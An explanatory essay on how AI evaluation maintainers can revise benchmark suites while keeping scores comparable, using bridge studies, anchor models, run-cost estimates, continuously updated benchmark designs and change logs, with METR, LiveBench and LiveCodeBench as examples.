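Maintainers can link two versions of a benchmark most directly by running some of the same models on both. Those runs may become impossible later, because companies retire old models and old infrastructure stops working. Maintainers therefore need to plan a revision before anyone switches to the new version.

### Rules to set first

The plan starts with a written rule for which tasks the suite represents and how maintainers select them. METR drew this lesson from its own revision. It had previously described its selection principles in several places, including the original paper, its requirements for outside contributors and a blog post. The rule also has to cover how to choose among tasks of similar length, because tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for AI. For example, maintainers could accept the first 20 tasks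 in each length band that pass the quality checks, whether or not current models solve them.

Maintainers should also decide in advance which changes require a new version number. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* gives such a rule for a public collection of more than 200 evaluation tasks that run in Inspect. Each task has a version such as 3-A. The number goes up after any change that could make a model's old and new results non-comparable, such as a new prompt, a change to the dataset or a bug fix that affects results. The letter changes when users have to start the evaluation differently, for example because a setting was renamed.

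Maintainers can apply this rule without running any models, because it depends only on the kind of change. But the version number goes up by one whether the revision is a small scoring fix or a complete rebuild. For larger revisions, maintainers can measure the difference with a bridge study and set a limit on its size. If the limit is 2 points, they should keep the old version number only if the whole confidence interval is within 2 points of zero. A difference of 0.5 ± 1 point passes. A difference of 0.5 ± 4 points fails, although it is not statistically significant, because the true shift could be more than 4 points. If maintainers only required a non-significant difference, they could almost always keep the old number by running a small, noisy study.

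Before seeing a revision's results, benchmark maintainers should set a limit on how much it may change scores, because they don't yet know which limit would make the trend look better. They should also compare each change with the first release of the current version, since five changes of 1 point each would pass individually but could move scores by 5 points in total. They need a separate limit for changes in the gap between weak and strong models, because a revision can widen that gap without changing the average score.

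### Choosing anchor models

Costa recommends choosing anchor models from across the old version's score range and from different model families. He also suggests repeatedly testing the same panel of open-weight models, because an evaluator who saves their published parameters can run them indefinitely. The evaluator should also save the software that runs them, because the same open model can score differently when different hosts run it.

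METR already has some candidates. Its update log lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, several Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking among the models it added in 2025. But none of the 35 open-weight models in Costa's sample has a horizon on TH1.1.

Open models can't cover the top of the range while the best models are closed. For closed models, maintainers need to watch retirement dates and run the new tasks first on the models about to be retired, as METR did with two OpenAI models. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records a less careful sequence at Android Bench, a test of AI models on Android programming. On 8 July, the maintainers announced a move to a new framework and archived six models, including OpenAI's open models GPT OSS 120B and 20B. If archiving means that they will not test these models again, they gave up two models that anyone can still run, at a time when they needed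 anchors.

### What the runs would cost

To avoid a bundled change like Epoch's, maintainers should change one part at a time. If they want to release everything together, they should test the old and new parts in different combinations. When both the suite and the infrastructure are new, testing every combination means running each anchor model on both suites, on both the old and new infrastructure.

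METR makes six runs per task, so one model needs 228 × 6 = 1,368 runs on the new suite. (METR's own figure is about 1,000.) The old suite needs 170 × 6 = 1,020. Testing all four combinations takes 4,776 runs per model, or 23,880 for five models. An evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks, so the 20 evaluations would take at least 20 to 40 weeks if run one after another.

The cost would be much lower because the suites overlap. METR left 102 tasks unchanged and corrected only the human time for another 13, so a model faces the same 115 tasks in both suites. The old suite has 55 other tasks and the new one has 113. METR also had stored results for the old suite on the old infrastructure. The table counts only the new runs that five models would need.

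| Runs for five models | New runs | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| New suite on new infrastructure | 6,840 | The combined effect of both changes |
| The same, plus old suite on new infrastructure | 8,490 | The effect of each change, if the infrastructure changes first |
| All four combinations | 11,880 | Also whether the infrastructure affects the two suites differently |
| All four combinations, two runs per task | 3,960 | The same, but with up to 1.7 times the random error |

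METR would have to make the first 6,840 runs anyway to put the five models on the new suite. The full design adds 5,040 runs, fewer than four ordinary evaluations require. These extra runs also take less preparation than testing new models, since METR already knows how the anchors behave. Evaluations can also overlap. METR added five models between 3 and 20 February 2026, according to its log.

In a comparison with stored results, any change a company has made to a hosted model since the old runs will look like an effect of the infrastructure. Rerunning a few tasks on the old system would reveal a large change.

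If maintainers don't have the resources for the full design, the best addition is to run the old suite on the new infrastructure. This takes 1,650 runs for five models, about half as many as running the new suite on the old infrastructure, and maintainers don't have to keep the old system running. However, it can't test for an interaction between suite and infrastructure, which may have occurred with o3. METR could have tested for one in Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of its five models, with 678 more runs of the new suite on Vivaria.

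Running each task fewer times saves more. Two runs may be enough to estimate a time horizon, but they weaken the comparison between the two systems, which depends mainly on how much results vary between runs.

Five models are also too few for a precise link, since Costa estimates that detecting a 10% stretch of the scale would take 31 models. Maintainers can run as many models as possible on the new suite and a handful in all four combinations. METR's design was similar.

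### Keeping both series for a while

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes two ways to compare models when a revision makes old and new scores no longer comparable. Evaluators can *backfill* by running older models on the new version, or *freeze* by running new models on the old one. The document's example uses illustrative scores for MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions with a longer time limit in version 4 than in version 3.

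| | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.0% | 95.5% |

The gap between GPT-4o on version 3 and GPT-5 on version 4 is 4.6 points. When both models take the same version, the gap is 3.1 or 3.5 points, depending on the version. These same-version gaps are smaller than the standard errors of the individual scores, so real results like these would not show that GPT-5 is better.

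Freezing an old version works only as long as that version still runs. Inspect Evals explains how to install past versions, but version 3 of MLE-Bench skips one competition because it is no longer available, so nobody can run the earlier version in full.

METR's page lets readers switch between the TH1.0 and TH1.1 series, but the old series ends in November 2025. METR could have extended it by also running the next few models on the 55 tasks that exist only in the old suite. At six runs per task, this would have added 330 runs per model, a 24% increase. The overlap between the two series would then have included models that nobody had seen when METR chose the new tasks. Runs on the old tasks become less useful as the old suite saturates, so a few models would have been enough.

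### Suites designed to change

Some benchmarks avoid occasional large revisions by changing continuously. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives every programming problem a date so that evaluators can choose a period to test. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) replaces part of a broader test on a schedule. A third option is to keep a core of tasks fixed and rotate the rest.

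| Design | What happens to old models | What readers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Dated windows (LiveCodeBench) | They keep their results on old problems but need runs on new ones | Models with results for the same period |
| Scheduled replacement (LiveBench) | 40–50 models answer the new questions and the others drop out | Models in the same release |
| Frozen core with rotating tasks | Their results on the core stay valid | All models, but only on the core |

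LiveCodeBench collects problems from three competition websites. A model should be tested only on problems released after its training data ends, so a fair comparison of two models uses problems released after the later of their cut-off dates. Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards than on earlier ones, and that GPT-4o's results dropped for problems from November 2023. Both models had probably seen some of the older problems in training.

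With results for each problem, anyone can recalculate scores for any period without new runs, as long as the models have already attempted the problems. However, the problems from a later period may be harder or easier. In the original data, the share of problems labelled hard barely changed, from 24% of all 511 problems to 25% of the 349 released from September 2023. But the labels are based on each website's own ratings, which might shift over the years.

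A short period also makes scores less precise. The 511 problems cover 13 months, so a model with a cut-off three months before the end would have about 118 usable problems. At a score of 50%, the standard error would be 4.6 points, compared with 2.2 on the full set.

The design works only while someone keeps adding problems. *USA* (2026), a September paper on training language agents, still used the sixth release, whose 1,055 problems date from April 2025 or earlier. None of them is certain to be new to a model trained on later data. Dating the problems also doesn't keep scores comparable when the scoring changes. LiveCodeBench once removed many of its test cases to make scoring faster, and announced the new default while it was still updating the leaderboard.

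LiveBench started with 18 tasks in six categories, and its maintainers planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month. They keep new questions private for a month. To limit the work of evaluation, they keep about two versions of each model family, so at most 50 models answer 200 questions a month. This requires 10,000 answers, while rerunning all 1,000 questions would require 50,000.

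White and colleagues report that LiveBench's rankings before and after each of its first two updates had a correlation above 0.997. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because most of the questions stayed the same. The first update added 90 questions, and the second replaced 132 of 1,000. The rankings could differ much more from the original ones once LiveBench has replaced every question.

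Average scores for models present throughout fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. If that continued, an unchanged model's score would fall by about 7% in a year of monthly updates. The fall is partly deliberate, because the maintainers replace the oldest and currently easiest tasks. Plotting the top score from each release would therefore understate progress.

LiveBench's composition has also changed. *Position* (2026) analysed LiveBench results on 21 datasets in seven categories. The overall score was originally the plain average of the category scores. Under that rule, adding a seventh category reduces the weight of each of the other six from 17% to 14%.

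Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed task set and scoring rubric, so models within one release are comparable. Inspect Evals' *LiveBench* lets users select a release by date, so they can test a new model on old questions. A longer trend has to link successive releases through the models that each consecutive pair has in common. Errors accumulate with each link, so if six links each have an independent standard error of 1 point, the combined standard error is about 2.4 points.

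A frozen core of tasks avoids the need to link scores through a chain of versions, because every model attempts the same core tasks. METR's 102 unchanged tasks amount to an unplanned core. But a core eventually saturates and, like any set of anchors, may leak. Maintainers can keep it private and replace a small part at each revision. This brings back the chain, but with far more tasks shared between consecutive versions.

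Dated windows work well in fields with a steady supply of new problems, such as programming contests. Scheduled replacement is better for comparing current models than for measuring growth over years. A frozen core is more practical for a suite like METR's, where a task can take experts days, because maintainers can't produce hundreds of new tasks every few months.

### Version numbers and change logs

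Epoch AI numbers each version of its SWE-bench Verified evaluation and notes whether it expects existing scores to change. It released three more versions within a month after the February upgrade to version 2.0.0 and expected none of them to affect existing scores.

| Version | Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0.1 | 13 February | Newer version of Inspect |
| 2.0.2 | 13 February | Claude Code and Codex added, token counting fixed for Google's models, new OpenAI tools |
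| 2.0.3 | 6 March | Tidier logic for giving tools to newer OpenAI models |

Readers can use these notes to decide which results to combine, but the notes give expectations rather than test results. Epoch's expectation for version 2.0.2 is reasonable because the changes did not apply to any model it had already evaluated. The new version of Inspect, however, could in principle affect every model's results. Rerunning one inexpensive model would catch a serious fault, although a single run could not detect a shift of a point or two.

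METR's log is organised by date and mainly lists new models. The entry for 3 March 2026 mentions the corrected fitting mistake, but only a separate METR note shows how much it changed the horizons. The log has no entry for the move to TH1.1, which METR explains elsewhere on the page. It lists GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November and again in February but does not show that the second estimate comes from the new suite. Including the suite version in each entry would prevent confusion.

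In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the human standard for each level from the second-best player to the median player and raised the maximum score per level from 1.0 to 1.15 times the human standard. Its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) gives both the old and new rules, so anyone with a model's action counts can recalculate its score. For games that changed, it also lists codes for the old and new files, so evaluators can check which version a model played.

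Maintainers should also record repairs made outside the normal schedule. LiveBench (2024) announced in June 2024 that it had removed a reasoning task because ambiguous parsing of the answers gave misleading results. Without that notice, readers might have attributed the resulting score changes to the models.

### Is the documentation worth the effort?

Developers now replace models within weeks, so an evaluator may prefer to spend its limited time on the next model. METR could evaluate almost four more models with the 5,040 extra runs in the full design.

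But that cost comes from the extra runs, and documentation takes much less work. Inspect automatically records the versions of the evaluation and software packages in each log. A change-log entry takes a few sentences, and the maintainers of Inspect Evals require one for every new version of any evaluation in their collection.

Publishing the results of individual runs takes more work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that the extra work is manageable because evaluators already have the responses and only need to convert, check and upload them. It recommends keeping the original task, the exact input, the model's settings, the response and the score. For tasks that could leak, it suggests restricted access or publication after a fixed delay. It concedes that combining data from many evaluators would take sustained effort.

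Good records are also more valuable when models are replaced quickly. A single model's score soon loses its practical importance, but the trend remains useful, and researchers can't rerun a retired model to fill a gap. In Costa's audit, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's TH1.1 programme, so one undocumented change there could distort most of the evidence he collected.

An evaluator with little time can reserve the full design for a new suite or new infrastructure. Even then, the evaluator should first run the closed models that are about to be retired. Runs of saved open-weight models can wait, as long as the evaluator keeps the old infrastructure working.
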